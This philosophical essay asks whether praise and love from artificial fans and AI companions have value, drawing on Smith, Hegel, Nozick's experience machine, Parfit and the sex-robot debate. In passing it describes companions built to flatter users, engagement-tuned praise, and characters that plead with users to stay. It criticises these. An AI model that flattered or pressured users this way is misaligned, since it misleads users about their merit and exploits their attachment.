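The outcome would also depend on what the fans rewarded. Fans who love everything she uploads would give her little reason to practise. But she has been singing to almost nobody for years, and many people in her position give up, so a few artificial listeners might keep her recording long enough to get better, as a parent's exaggerated praise sometimes keeps a child at the piano. The experiment with amateur singers suggested earlier could also test this if it lasted several months. Researchers would count the hours the singers practised and the competitions they entered, and judges who didn't know which singers had artificial fans would rate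 recordings from before and after.

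## Is admiration worth having when nobody is admiring?

Suppose that Joan's artificial fans cheer her up, and that she practises as much as before and sees her friends just as often. Many people would still think she is missing something, because nobody admires her. The argument for that view goes roughly like this:

1. Admiration is valuable because somebody who can judge the matter, and who was free to think otherwise, thinks well of a person for something she has really done.
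2. An artificial admirer can't judge, or would have praised anything, or isn't somebody at all.
3. So an artificial admirer's praise lacks the value that makes admiration worth having.

The conclusion follows if the two claims before it are true, but the praise might still be valuable in some other way, as a hot bath is.

### Adam Smith on deserving praise

In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, Adam Smith distinguished the love of praise from the love of praiseworthiness, the desire to deserve praise whether or not anyone gives it. He thought praise pleases sensible people mainly as evidence that they deserve it. Someone who applauds us for a thing we never did, he wrote, "applauds not us, but another person". He also thought a woman who wears make-up should take little pleasure in compliments on her complexion, because they remind her what people would think of her real one.

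Smith also considered a man who bribes every judge in his lawsuit. He may win the case, but the verdict can't assure him that he was in the right. If he had only wanted to know that, he would never have bribed them. An app setting that makes the fans more enthusiastic is the same kind of bribe, so Joan has good reason not to use it if she wants to find out whether she can sing.

Smith thought that the less sure we are of our own opinions, the more we need other people's. Mathematicians can check their proofs. Smith had heard that the public neglected Newton's *Principia* for years, and he doubted that this disturbed Newton for even a quarter of an hour. Poets can't check their work this way, and Racine gave up writing for the stage after a lukewarm reception for *Phaedra*. Singing is more like poetry, because Joan can measure whether she is in tune but not whether the song is moving. She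 therefore depends on listeners, and careless ones can mislead her.

It is harder to accept Smith's claim that only the weakest and most superficial people are much delighted by praise they know they haven't earned. Fogg and Nass found that even flattery people know to be empty can cheer them up. This doesn't refute Smith, because a better mood isn't great delight. But he probably underestimated how well empty praise works, though he could still be right about what it is worth.

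Smith thought praise matters partly as evidence of merit, but he wrote that it is also "of some consequence upon its own account", and that very few people are satisfied with private knowledge of their merits until others acknowledge them. If praise mattered only as evidence, a reliable measuring instrument would be as good as an admirer. Smith didn't regard the desire for acknowledgment as a vice, since even a wise person may want deserved fame.

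### Recognition from someone who has no choice

In *The Phenomenology of Mind*, G. W. F. Hegel argues that people need other minds because they become fully self-conscious only when another self-conscious being acknowledges them. He imagines two people who fight to the death for this acknowledgement. If one kills the other, the winner has nobody left to recognise him. If one gives in for fear of dying, he becomes a bondsman and the winner becomes his master. The master gets recognition, but it is "one-sided and unequal". It comes from someone he has made dependent on him, so it can't assure him of what he fought to prove.

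The twentieth-century philosopher Alexandre Kojève built much of his thought on this passage. *Introduction To the Reading of Alexandre Kojève* explains that he considered mastery an "existential impasse", because the master has risked his life for the good opinion of someone he treats as a thing.

If nobody is behind the messages Joan receives, she is like the winner of the fight who killed his rival. If her admirer is sentient but built to adore her, she is like the master. A preprint, *Digital Mayflies* (2026), proposes something in between, in which AI companions have no independent consciousness but acquire a temporary personhood within the relationship by relying on the user's mind. Such an admirer would be even more dependent than a bondsman, and its good opinion of Joan would partly be her own opinion of herself.

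Hegel's standard is too demanding for fame, though. He thinks recognition has to be mutual, and that "action from one side only would be useless". A famous singer has never heard of most of her fans, but their admiration still seems to be worth something. A more reasonable requirement is that she could respect their judgement if she met them. Hegel was also explaining how anyone comes to have a sense of self. Joan already has friends and colleagues who treat her as a person, and she doesn't lose that by adding bots.

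The philosopher Axel Honneth developed Hegel's idea into a theory of three kinds of recognition. Juchniewicz (2024), in *Towards (Unilateral) Recognition of “the Technological Other”*, lists them as love, legal respect, and esteem for someone's abilities or contributions. Joan wants love from a partner and esteem from fans. Love depends much less on merit, since a mother doesn't love her son for doing well in an audition. Joan's partner could love her while being a poor judge of singing, so the argument about competent judges applies mainly to the fans.

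### Why nobody can order esteem

Stephen Darwall's paper "Two Kinds of Respect" (1977) helps explain why admiration loses value when someone can demand it. Recognition respect means giving something its proper weight when deciding what to do, and everyone deserves it equally. Appraisal respect means thinking well of someone for their qualities, and people deserve it to different degrees. If Joan enters a competition, she can insist that the judges listen to her whole song but not that they like it, and their approval would mean little if she could demand it. In *A Short History and Theory of Respect*, Mordacci instead distinguishes hierarchical from egalitarian respect and argues that the hierarchical kind is more fundamental. This hardly changes Joan's case, because fans' admiration is unequal under either distinction.

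Brennan and Pettit, in *The Economy of Esteem*, make a similar point in economic terms. They call esteem untradable because nobody can buy another person's good opinion. People can compete for it only through performance, publicity and presentation. Joan could pay for singing lessons or a promotional video, but not for a listener to think she is good.

A separate paper by Brennan and Pettit (2004) describes the simplest form of esteem as one person's spontaneous reaction to seeing what another does. People don't usually choose to be impressed, so it is odd to require that an admirer be free to withhold admiration. Maeve might hate to admit how good Joan's last verse was, and her admiration would be worth more to Joan because it was reluctant. It probably matters instead that nobody has fixed the reaction in advance, so that Joan would have got a different one if she had sung badly.

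### Five hard cases

Four separate conditions are now involved, and an admirer can meet some of them without the others.

| Admirer | Is somebody there? | Can they judge? | Would worse work get a worse verdict? | Is the verdict about the real person? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine rating a player's game | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Courtier praising the king's poems | Yes | Perhaps | No | In form only |
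| Fan of a false persona | Yes | Perhaps | Yes | No |
| AI that assesses a song honestly | Probably not | To some extent | Yes | Yes |
| Sentient AI built to adore its user | Yes | Perhaps | No | In form only |

A chess engine plays better than any human, so if it finds no mistakes in a long game, the player has excellent evidence that she played well. Like Smith's mathematicians, she can be sure of her merit without an audience. But she will probably still want to show the game to her chess club, even though its members are much worse at judging chess, because she wants them to be impressed and the engine isn't impressed by anything.

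A courtier who would praise any poem his king wrote is conscious and may know a great deal about poetry, but the king learns nothing from his praise. Making artificial admirers conscious therefore wouldn't be enough to make their admiration valuable. If the courtier secretly loves the poems, the king has the esteem he wants but has no way of finding out.

Deception spoils admiration only if it concerns the thing that people admire. Suppose a fan adores an online singer called Delphine, who has Joan's face and a voice generated by software. The fan is sincere and may have good taste, but by Smith's reasoning the admiration belongs to somebody other than Joan. If Delphine instead had an invented life story and Joan's real voice, a fan who loved the voice would be admiring something Joan had done. Plenty of singers perform under a stage name without making their fans' admiration worthless.

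The honest AI is the most awkward case for anyone who thinks a machine's opinion of a song is worthless. Suppose a program rates Joan's first verse as dull and the long note near the end as lovely, and would have rated another recording differently. Its developers could train it to predict what experienced listeners think, and test it on recordings not used in training. Smith thought a neglected person could take real comfort from how others would regard him "if they were better informed". A program like this could estimate how such listeners would regard Joan's singing, perhaps more reliably than twenty polite regulars at a folk club. She still wouldn't have any listeners, but a favourable assessment would be a reason to look for some.

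Human fans are often less competent judges than the honest AI. Many people in a screaming crowd couldn't explain what makes one singer better than another. A strict version of the argument would dismiss their admiration too, but few singers would agree. A less strict version treats the conditions as matters of degree, so an ignorant fan's admiration is worth something, though less than an expert's. Joan then faces a trade-off when the AI is a better judge than a human fan, because the AI isn't anybody.

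A sentient AI built to adore Joan might actually feel something when she sings. Hegel would object that it is dependent on her, but humans don't choose what they are disposed to love either. Evolution presumably shaped parents to dote on their children, and we don't think less of parental love for that. But nobody treats a parent's delight at a child's drawing as evidence that the drawing is good. Leaving aside whether it would be wrong to create such an AI, it might offer Joan something close to love, but its admiration would be no evidence that she sings well.

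Designers could instead give a sentient AI a taste in music without deciding whom it would like. If it then preferred Joan to Maeve, it would be hard to say why its admiration counted for less than a human's. Humans also get their tastes from processes they don't control, such as hearing their parents' records. So the argument rules out valuable admiration from products whose praise is decided before the user has done anything, but not from every possible machine.

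### Manufactured recognition

"Manufactured recognition" is a recent term for responses that look like recognition but that a system generates from a profile of the user's behaviour to keep her engaged. One proposed test for it uses behavioural twins, two different people who have behaved in exactly the same way. If the system treats them identically, it is responding to the profile and has no regard for either person in particular.

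This test suits love better than admiration. Joan might well mind if her partner would have been just as devoted to anyone who typed the same messages. But a fair judge should give identical performances the same marks, whoever the performer is, which is why many orchestras hold auditions behind a screen. A better test of admiration would keep the same singer and vary the quality of the performance. Joan could upload a careless recording and see whether her fans still called it the best they had ever heard.

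Even for love, the twin test may be too strict. A husband who had met his wife's exact behavioural twin first might have married the twin. Most people would accept this about their own marriages, perhaps a little uneasily, because part of what they value is the history they have shared since.

The aim of keeping users engaged is a more serious problem. WishRoll and Inworld chose their characters' voices partly by how players rated them. If a system produces whatever brings the user back, its praise is poor evidence of merit, even when accurate. Developers could fix this by training the system for a different goal, so the objection is to how companies build artificial admirers, not to machines as such. The idea also comes with a prediction that long use will weaken people's ability to recognise one another, but this is a conjecture, and testing it would take a large randomised trial.

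### Do users fail to respect themselves?

What Joan gives the software in return might also be a problem, according to van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen (2025) in *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity*. They start from a view of dignity on which people have the authority to make claims on each other, and respect each other by recognising that authority. A chatbot has no such authority and can't recognise anyone else's, so a user who behaves towards it as she would towards a person offers respect that she cannot get back. They think she thereby fails in her duty to respect her own dignity.

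The journal version, *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity* (2026), applies this to looking up information, customer service, advice and companionship. A story about the Roman emperor Caligula, who supposedly planned to make his horse a consul, illustrates the idea. A senator who humbly petitioned the horse would have degraded himself, even though the horse had done nothing wrong.

Applied to chatbots, though, the argument seems too harsh on ordinary politeness. People thank chatbots out of habit, just as they talk to dogs and swear at printers, without any obvious loss of dignity. It may also be too harsh on make-believe. Trevor doesn't mistake his "diet girlfriend" for a real one, so he may not be offering her the kind of respect people owe each other.

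The complaint is more convincing when a companion pleads with the user to stay. If Joan stays up all night because she believes she owes it to her artificial partner, she gives up sleep for an obligation she doesn't have, which would be a failure of self-respect in a fairly ordinary sense. Developers could prevent most such cases by not letting the characters beg.

Whether a user is deferring to the software or playing along depends on what she believes about it, so two users could type the same apology and mean different things. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026), which draws on 13 interviews, 43 survey responses and more than 41,000 Reddit posts and comments, found that people's ideas of their companions depended on how much agency they thought the companion had and how much autonomy the platform allowed it.

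The complaint applies much more to companions than to fans. If Joan reads a thousand adoring comments without answering any of them, she hasn't treated the software as a person. Her fans' admiration might be worthless, but she wouldn't have demeaned herself by enjoying it.

### If it behaves like a friend

In *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship* (2019), the philosopher John Danaher argues that we can value a machine's friendship even if the machine has no inner life. He considers Aristotle's highest kind of friendship, in which friends share values and wish each other well for their own sake. Sceptics say a robot could only pretend to do this. Danaher replies that we can't directly observe what our human friends feel either. We believe they care about us because of how they act, so if a robot acted the same way consistently enough, we would have the same grounds for calling it a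 friend.

He is right that behaviour is most of the evidence we have about other people, but we also know something about where that behaviour comes from. Other people have brains like ours, and we know from our own experience what someone usually feels when they say "I loved your song". When we learn that somebody is working from a script, we stop assuming they mean what they say, even if the performance was flawless. Joan knows, or could find out, that a company instructed her admirers to adore her.

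Danaher's standard would also disqualify most of the artificial admirers now on sale. Real fans get bored or prefer the early recordings, and some leave for another singer. An audience that never does any of this isn't behaving like an audience, so Danaher's defence would cover only a product that is much less reliably admiring than the one Joan asked for. Status comes a little closer to meeting the standard because its characters can turn on the player, but that helps only if they do so at least partly because of what the player posts.

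Another defence starts from Hegel himself. Juchniewicz describes Nolen Gertz's view that, at the start of the struggle for recognition, the other party need only appear to be conscious. Gertz's main example is American soldiers in Iraq who bonded with their bomb-disposal robots and treated them as members of the team. Juchniewicz accepts this view for the start of the struggle but finds it hard to maintain for the whole process. The example also doesn't help Joan, because the soldiers plainly cared about the robots, but that is no reason to think the robots admired the soldiers.

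*Geist in the Machine* (2026) quotes the standard view that recognition requires "genuine consciousness on both sides", but suggests that encounters with AI may involve another, "nonconscious" form of recognition. Part of its reasoning is that other people help to make each of us who we are, and that a machine trained on human language belongs, in a distorted way, to that "we". This has some merit, because a language model's remarks about Joan's phrasing derive from what thousands of people have written about singing, so they do convey human standards to her. But those people have never heard her and don't know her song exists, so they can't admire it.

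### Comfort and rehearsal

Artificial admirers are easier to defend if we give up the claim that they recognise anyone. People get comfort from films, prayers and old songs written for someone else, and this comfort may not depend on anyone knowing about the person comforted. Alberts, Keeling and McCroskery (2024), in *Should agentic conversational AI change how we think about ethics?*, argue that how a system makes a user feel treated matters morally in itself, whatever the system can intend. One of their examples of apparent passive aggression is a message reading "You took 0 steps today! Well done!" If that message can hurt a user with no contempt behind it, a kind one can presumably help even if nobody cares about the user.

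This defence is good as far as it goes, and the argument set out at the start doesn't contradict it, but anyone who makes it concedes a lot. If the fans are only a comfort, they compete with other comforts, such as a bath or an hour of television, and a company would have no reason to describe them as people who love the user's voice. Muldoon and Parke (2025), in *Cruel companionship*, argue that AI companions promise intimacy while shutting out genuinely reciprocal relationships. Where that happens, the comfort keeps users from what they wanted. The trials described earlier suggest that this happens to some users but don't show that it happens to most.

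Rehearsal is a more ambitious use. Leuenberger points out in *How AI Companions Influence Who You Take Yourself to Be* that people can try out idealised versions of themselves, or entirely different characters, with an AI without fear of judgement. They may also become more confident, and the conversations can prompt reflection as a diary does. None of this requires the AI to admire anyone. Pilots get real practice from flight simulators, and Joan could get used to singing in front of a simulated crowd before she tries the folk club.

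But the features that make artificial admirers comforting also make them worse for practice. Leuenberger notes that an agreeable companion is poorly suited to correcting a user's self-deception, partly because it has only the information the user chooses to share and can't observe how she behaves with other people. Leuenberger suggests letting users adjust how agreeable it is. To prepare for the folk club, Joan would need to make her simulated crowd disagreeable enough that some of them talked through her song.

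## What does the experience machine show about simulated status?

Artificial fans might comfort Joan even though nobody admires her. If only a person's experiences can make her life better or worse for her, that comfort improves Joan's life, and the lack of real admirers does not make it worse. The best-known argument against this view uses Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that gives its user any experiences she wants, though the events she experiences aren't real.

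In *The Experience Machine* (Nozick, 1974), the user floats in a tank while scientists stimulate her brain so that she seems to be writing a great novel or making a friend. She picks two years of experiences at a time from a large library, and once inside she thinks it is all real. Everyone else can have a machine too, so nobody needs her to stay out. Nozick expected his readers to refuse, and suggested three reasons. People want to do things, and often want the experience of doing them only because they want to do them. They want to be a certain sort of person, but somebody who has spent years in a tank isn't brave or kind or anything else in particular. Many also want contact with something deeper than a world that humans have made.

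Nozick's target is the theory that only experiences matter to well-being, meaning how good someone's life is for her. The most famous version is hedonism, on which only pleasure and pain matter. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. If only experiences mattered to well-being, life in the machine would be better for most people than the life they have.
2. It wouldn't be better for them.
3. So something other than experience matters to well-being.

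The conclusion follows, so a hedonist has to reject the second claim. The evidence for that claim is mostly that people don't want to plug in, but wanting something, such as wealth, doesn't make it good. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, the argument works better as an inference to the best explanation. Many people care about reality for its own sake, and perhaps the best explanation is that reality is worth caring about. Anyone who can explain the refusals another way can resist this version of the argument, and several philosophers have tried.

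In 1989, Nozick described a case closer to Joan's, since she isn't proposing to live in a tank. He imagined children who grow up proud of their art, while critics and the children's friends are "just pretending to admire" it and snigger behind their backs. Few of us would want that life for our children. Nozick argued that people in this position want the admiration to be real, and enjoy it only because they think it is.

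### The businessman who died happy

The philosopher Shelly Kagan's deceived businessman is the well-known case closest to simulated esteem. *Has the deceived businessman been deceiving philosophers?* (Weijers, 2017) retells it with two men who both die believing they had a loving wife, adoring children, a successful business and the respect of their community. One was right, but the other's wife was cheating on him, his children and neighbours were using him, and his partner had been stealing from the firm, which was about to go bankrupt. The two men had the same experiences, so a hedonist has to say that their lives were equally good for them, which most people find hard to believe.

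Some philosophers add a deathbed scene in which a friend tells the second man the truth. He would probably conclude that his life had gone much worse than he had thought. It would be odd for him to decide that it had gone very well until he learned the truth, or to be angrier with his friend than with his wife.

People the businessman trusts have betrayed him, he is mistaken about what they think, and nobody respects him. If Joan took her artificial fans for people, she would be mistaken and nobody would be admiring her, but nobody would be laughing at her. If she knows they are software, she isn't mistaken either. Nobody admires her, but that was already true before she downloaded the app. So the businessman's story gives Joan no reason to avoid artificial fans if she knows what they are. It does suggest that her life would lack something that a singer with real fans has, even if her evenings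 felt exactly like the singer's.

Weijers thinks the story is unfair to hedonists. A wife who despises her husband would presumably hug him less tenderly, so it's hard to imagine that his experiences would be the same as those of a man whose wife loves him. Even if they were the same, the honest life would also include truth, so someone who doubts that truth matters much should still choose it in case it does.

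Weijers therefore wrote a story in which someone is happier deceived than she would have been otherwise. Jenny and Fred are happily married atheists who love discussing the case against religion. Fred secretly converts, but keeps up the conversations because Jenny enjoys them, and his new faith makes him put more effort into the marriage. Jenny dies without finding out, after a happier life than she would have had with a husband who had nothing to hide. It's much less obvious that she would have been better off with the truth. Fred behaves a little like a sycophantic chatbot, since he agrees with Jenny to please her. But he also loves her, so at most the story shows that some deception can be worthwhile in a relationship that is otherwise real.

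In *Me and My Life*, Kagan (1994) also argues that philosophers have confused whether a person is well off with whether her life is going well. This distinction may explain why people are torn about such cases. The deceived businessman might have been well off, because he felt fine, even though his life went badly. Similarly, artificial fans could be good for Joan on a lonely evening without making her life as a singer any more successful.

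### Pleasure, desire and a list of good things

Several theories remain if we reject the view that only experience matters. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, Parfit (1984) divides theories of well-being into three kinds, which have different implications for Joan.

On hedonistic theories, the best life for someone is the happiest one. Joan's fans are good for her if she enjoys them more than what she would have done instead, after subtracting any later misery. Knowing that they are software matters only if it affects how she feels, so a hedonist might have a reason to keep the truth from her if she would never find out. But Parfit describes a version of hedonism that ranks experiences by what the person prefers. He mentions that Freud, near the end of his life, refused painkillers because he would rather think in torment than be confused and euphoric. Joan might likewise prefer an hour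 of honest criticism to an hour of cheering, and this version would then rank the criticism higher, even if it was less pleasant.

According to desire-based theories, how well a life goes depends on how far the person's desires are fulfilled. In the version that Parfit calls the Success Theory, only desires about one's own life count, but they can go unfulfilled without one's knowing. A parent in exile who wanted to raise his children well has a worse life if his mistakes ruin theirs, even if he never finds out. Likewise, a million convincing bots wouldn't fulfil Joan's desire for people to admire her singing, though they may completely fulfil a desire for an hour of make-believe. The theory doesn't always count against the experience machine, because it implies that anyone who really wants to live in the machine would be better off there.

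Parfit also shows why it is a mistake just to add up fulfilled desires. He imagines injecting someone with a drug that gives no pleasure but makes her wake every morning with a strong desire for another dose, and giving her all she needs. This would fulfil many strong desires, but it is hard to see how it would improve her life. He thinks it's more plausible to count only what a person wants for her life as a whole, or for a large part of it. An app could do something similar by giving Joan a craving for applause every evening and satisfying it. On Parfit's preferred version, those evenings would count for little if she would rather not live like that.

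Objective-list theories hold that some things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. Parfit's examples of good things include knowledge and developing one's abilities, and his examples of bad things include being deceived or manipulated. On such a list, it would be bad for Joan to mistake bots for people even if she didn't mind. If she knows they are bots, she isn't deceived, and the main issue is whether they manipulate her or take time from something better. Fame isn't among Parfit's examples, so an objective-list theorist could think Joan's lack of fans matters much less than she believes.

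| Theory | Joan thinks her fans are people | Joan knows they are software |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure-based | Good for her if she enjoys it and doesn't suffer later | The same, though she may enjoy it less |
| Desire-based | Bad for her if she wants real fans or doesn't want anyone to fool her | Good if she wants make-believe, but no use if she wants real fans |
| Objective-list | Bad in one respect, because deception is bad for people | Depends on manipulation and on what the app replaces |

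The theories disagree most about a deceived user. If Joan knows her fans are simulated, enjoys the game and still goes to the folk club, none of the theories gives a strong reason to think the app is bad for her.

Parfit ends by suggesting a stricter view, that what is good for someone may be to have something worthwhile, such as mutual love, and also to want it strongly, with neither worth much alone. Joan's pleasure in feeling loved would then have little value if no one loved her. This seems too strict as a view of all pleasures, since a hot bath seems good simply because it is pleasant. It's more believable for pleasures that are about something, such as pride and feeling loved.

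### Would people really refuse?

Nozick didn't survey anyone about the experience machine. *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* (De Brigard, 2010) argues that people may refuse it because they don't want to give up the life they are used to, whether or not that life is real. Psychologists call this status quo bias, an unreasonable preference for leaving things as they are.

De Brigard tested this by reversing the story. He asked students to imagine learning that they had spent their whole lives in a computer program by mistake, and that they could now leave. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, 54 per cent wanted to return to reality when they were told nothing about their real lives. Only 13 per cent did when told they were really in a maximum-security prison, and 50 per cent when told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. If people cared mainly about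 reality, most of them should have wanted to leave.

But each group had only 24 students, so the gap between 54 and 50 per cent is a single student. Status quo bias alone also doesn't explain the results, because about half the students chose reality even though the machine was now the status quo. And those who stayed may have had a good reason, since leaving could have meant losing everyone they knew.

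Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, tried to remove the bias in both directions. When he gave 79 students Nozick's original story, 84 per cent preferred reality. He asked other students to advise a stranger called Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and had nearly all his best experiences there. About 55 per cent thought Boris should choose the machine. In a later talk, *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018), Weijers attributed 16 of the roughly 40 percentage points between the two results to removing distractions from the original story, 12 to choosing for a stranger, and 12 to Boris's divided past. So status quo bias probably matters, but isn't the whole explanation.

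Boris's advisers may also have valued reality but thought he would have far more fun in the machine. In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) therefore made the two lives equally happy, and 73 of 81 people recruited online chose reality for Boris. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that participants had no option to say the lives were equally good. But Rowland had asked them to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. A better objection is the one Weijers made about the businessman, that choosing reality involved no loss of happiness. Most people seem to put some value on reality, but this result doesn't show how much happiness they would give up for it.

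In *Nozick's experience machine*, Hindriks and Douven (2018) found that only 29 per cent of people chose the machine, but 53 per cent chose something more familiar, a pill that would give them pleasurable experiences. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is a different question, because the pill changes how people feel without giving them a false picture of the world. That criticism is fair, but the same difference makes the pill a better comparison for many users of simulated status. If Joan knows that her fans are software, she has a roughly accurate picture of the world and a feeling that doesn't fit it, like someone who has taken the pill.

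Weijers's 2018 talk also describes a machine that is close to an AI companion. Each machine holds one real person, who spends her time with simulated people, some of them improved versions of her favourite people and others new and interesting. Of 140 American adults, 42 per cent thought they should accept a permanent place. Another 101 people read that all their friends and family had already gone into machines of their own, and 68 per cent thought they should accept. Much of what people value in reality may therefore be the company of particular people. But an empty world would be miserable for reasons besides loneliness, and some respondents may have thought that the machines must be good if everyone they trusted had chosen one.

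Even a perfect survey wouldn't settle what is good for Joan. Nozick thought that contact with reality matters whether or not people want it. If status quo bias explains why people refuse the machine, their refusal is weaker evidence that reality matters, but it could still matter. Philosophers can't easily claim better judgement about this. In a study by Löhr, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 46 per cent of philosophers and 39 per cent of laypeople who chose reality had trouble imagining the story as written.

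### An hour a day, with a way out

Most users of Status or a companion app spend a limited time on it, can stop, and know that the characters are artificial. Once Nozick's user is inside the machine, she cannot limit her time there, leave, or know that her experiences are artificial. Nozick thought that the machine's pleasures could be "quite acceptable in limited doses" and that a visit might teach people something.

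Partial use removes Nozick's worry about what sort of person the user is, because Joan can spend an hour with her simulated fans and still be kind when she visits her sister in hospital. But partial use only weakens the worry about what she is missing. The average Status player in 2025 spent about a tenth of her waking hours in the game, assuming she slept eight hours a night. Someone who uses an app for only a small part of the day can still depend on it entirely for one area of her life. Joan might have a real job and real friends but get all her romance from software. Her love life would then be much more like that of the woman in the tank than her screen time suggests.

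The ability to leave also matters less than it seems to. It protects a user who tries artificial fame and finds it silly, but it does less for someone who has had an artificial partner for two years, because the relationship is now part of the life she is used to. The answers De Brigard's students gave suggest that people can become reluctant to leave a simulated life simply because it is theirs. Companions that plead with users to stay make this worse. If status quo bias makes Nozick's readers unreliable judges of the machine, it also distorts how long-term users judge their companions, so a company can't take their continued use as proof that they are better off.

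Knowing that the fans are artificial makes the biggest difference. *contact with reality* describes a machine that tricks its user into taking "card-board cut-outs", which disappear when she looks away, for real people. Joan's fans are much like the cut-outs, but nothing has interfered with her judgement. She also knows what they are for as long as she uses the app, whereas Nozick's user knowingly agrees to be deceived but forgets this once she is plugged in.

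This makes informed use much more like fiction than like the businessman's life. Someone who cries at a film doesn't believe that anyone has died, and nobody thinks she has made a mistake. Joan can likewise enjoy cheers for Delphine, her invented pop star, by imagining them. She doesn't need a false belief, as the businessman does to enjoy his neighbours' respect. But knowing that an admirer is software doesn't remove every deception, because a user can still believe its false praise of her own recording.

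Users may also know the truth without always having it in mind. One way to check is to ask how Joan would react to a reminder that nobody is there. If she were merely annoyed, as people are when somebody talks during a film, she was probably playing. If the reminder saddened her, at least some of her pleasure probably depended on forgetting. Users who react the second way are partly deceived even though every screen carries a label, so Nozick's objection still partly applies to them. Knowing the truth doesn't bring them any closer to being admired either, which matters if that is what they wanted.

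### Virtual islands and virtual fans

The philosopher David Chalmers goes further in defending virtual life, arguing in *Reality+* (2022) that virtual things are real and that people could live good lives in virtual worlds. Rodley's thesis *The Virtual Society* (2025), which builds on the book, explains that, unlike in Nozick's machine, users of the virtual reality Chalmers has in mind know where they are, can leave, and can bring their friends and family. They also make their own choices. Church Life Journal's *The Experience Machine Thought Experiment Expanded* quotes Chalmers as saying that even users of ordinary virtual reality aren't "simply living out a script". He therefore thinks that people can be genuinely brave or kind there.

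Chalmers also answers Nozick's complaint about man-made worlds by pointing out that many people already live in cities, which are highly artificial. Rodley replies that city people can still see the sky and feel the wind, and that a city is part of the same physical world as everything else. This hardly matters for Joan. The folk club's microphone and most of its songs are man-made too, so if she is unhappy with her artificial fans, the absence of nature won't be the reason.

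Even if virtual things are real, an artificial fan can be as real as a spreadsheet without being a person who admires Joan. Some virtual things do what the ordinary kind do, such as a virtual calculator that gives correct answers, but others don't, such as a virtual dinner, which doesn't feed anyone. A message from an artificial fan is a real message that Joan can read and enjoy, but it expresses admiration only if something admires her. A simulated person detailed enough to be conscious might do so, but the argument that virtual things are real doesn't show that the characters in today's apps are conscious.

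Chalmers's case is much stronger for virtual places that people share. If Joan puts on a headset and sings in a virtual club while twenty people listen through their avatars, she has really sung to twenty people, and some of them may remember her. Rodley gives the example of VRChat, a collection of virtual spaces where thousands or tens of thousands of people may be present at once. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn’t Matter*, points to people who find meaning and fulfilment in virtual worlds such as Second Life. But users of Second Life meet other people there, so their fulfilment is weak evidence that people could get the same from software alone.

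Chalmers also expects virtual worlds to remove much material scarcity. Everyone could have an idyllic island, because copying one costs almost nothing, and each person can enjoy their own no matter how many others exist. Human attention would stay scarce, because the folk club's regulars would have no more free evenings if the club moved into virtual reality.

If software replaced all twenty listeners in the virtual club, Joan would still have chosen the song and sung it, and she might have sung it well. Chalmers's arguments support that conclusion, but they don't show that the software's applause is esteem. If ten listeners were people and ten were bots with similar avatars, Joan would have some real admirers but wouldn't know which ones they were unless the club labelled the bots.

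## Does it matter that the user could never have the real thing?

If Joan will never have real fans, it seems fairer to compare the app with what she would otherwise do that evening, such as scroll through her phone alone, than to complain that its artificial fans don't admire her as real ones would. Similarly, someone who has no chance of a human partner gives up nothing by settling for software, as long as it does no other harm, and may gain some company. This is probably the best argument for supplying simulated status, because it holds even if the imitation is much worse than the original.

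Philosophers have examined this argument most closely in a debate about sex robots for people who can't find a partner or can't have sex without help.

### Celibacy or a robot

In *Pride or shame?*, Jecker (2020) argues that societies should consider giving older people with disabilities access to sex robots, because for some of them the alternative is celibacy. She uses the capability approach of the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, which measures well-being by what people are able to do and be. Jecker counts bonding with others and expressing emotion among the central human capabilities, and thinks that dignity requires a minimum of each.

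In *Sexual Rights, Disability and Sex Robots*, Di Nucci argues that if everyone had a right to sexual satisfaction, somebody would have a duty to provide it and would no longer be free to refuse. A robot could provide it without taking away anyone's right to refuse, as long as the robot isn't a person with that right. To those who find this a poor sort of sex life, Di Nucci replies that some food is better than no food. Danaher makes the same point in *A Defence of Sexual Inclusion*, arguing that a welfare payment of €200 a week doesn't make anyone a millionaire but is better than nothing.

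Much of this applies to people who are neither old nor disabled. Liberman points out in *Sexual Exclusion* that many disabled people have sex lives and many people without disabilities don't, so the problem to address is exclusion. Sorell argues in *Commentary on Jecker* that people who have never had a sex life may be worse off than couples who lose one after decades, and Jecker agrees in her reply that the loss can come at any age. Di Nucci's point about refusal also applies to Joan. No man has a duty to love her and no stranger has a duty to sit through her recordings, and bots don't require anyone to do either.

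The claim that a machine can supply what is missing applies less well to the love and esteem Joan wants. A robot can give someone real sexual pleasure, because that pleasure doesn't depend on the robot feeling any. Sorell accepts this, but he puts the robot on a spectrum with the vibrator and denies that it can provide a bond with someone else, since "affiliation requires two". Love and esteem also require two. Danaher's €200 is a small amount of real money, but a million bots don't provide even a small amount of esteem. Their admiration is more like board-game money, which is fun to have but can't buy anything in the shops.

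Liberman distinguishes between sexual pleasure, sex with a partner, and the social validation people get from being sexually active. She would provide mechanical help with pleasure and make it easier for people to find partners, but she wouldn't try to supply the validation. She argues that men lose status for being virgins only because of harmful ideas about masculinity, so it would be better to get rid of the stigma. That advice suits whatever part of Joan's unhappiness comes from people pitying her for being single at forty-three. It doesn't help with her singing, because admiring good singers isn't harmful.

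### A small chance and a large one

The argument is simplest if the chance of getting the real thing is zero. For most people it is above zero, and an imitation might lower it. Let V be the value to Joan of a real partner, b the benefit of an artificial one, and h any other harm the app does her, such as lost sleep. Her chance of finding a real partner is p without the app and q with it. On average, she can expect pV without the app and b + qV − h with it, so the app is better for her when

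b > (p − q)V + h.

Suppose a real partner is worth 100, an artificial one is worth 10, and there are no other harms.

| Chance without the app | Chance with the app | Expected loss | Benefit | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 1 | 10 | +9 |
| 40% | 20% | 20 | 10 | −10 |

The app halves the user's chance of having the real thing in both cases, but it is worth using only in the first. With these values, it is worth using only if it lowers that chance by less than ten percentage points. Someone whose chance is below 10 per cent can't lose that much, so the app would be good for her even if it reduced her chance to zero. Someone with a 40 per cent chance would be better off without it unless it left her with more than 30 per cent.

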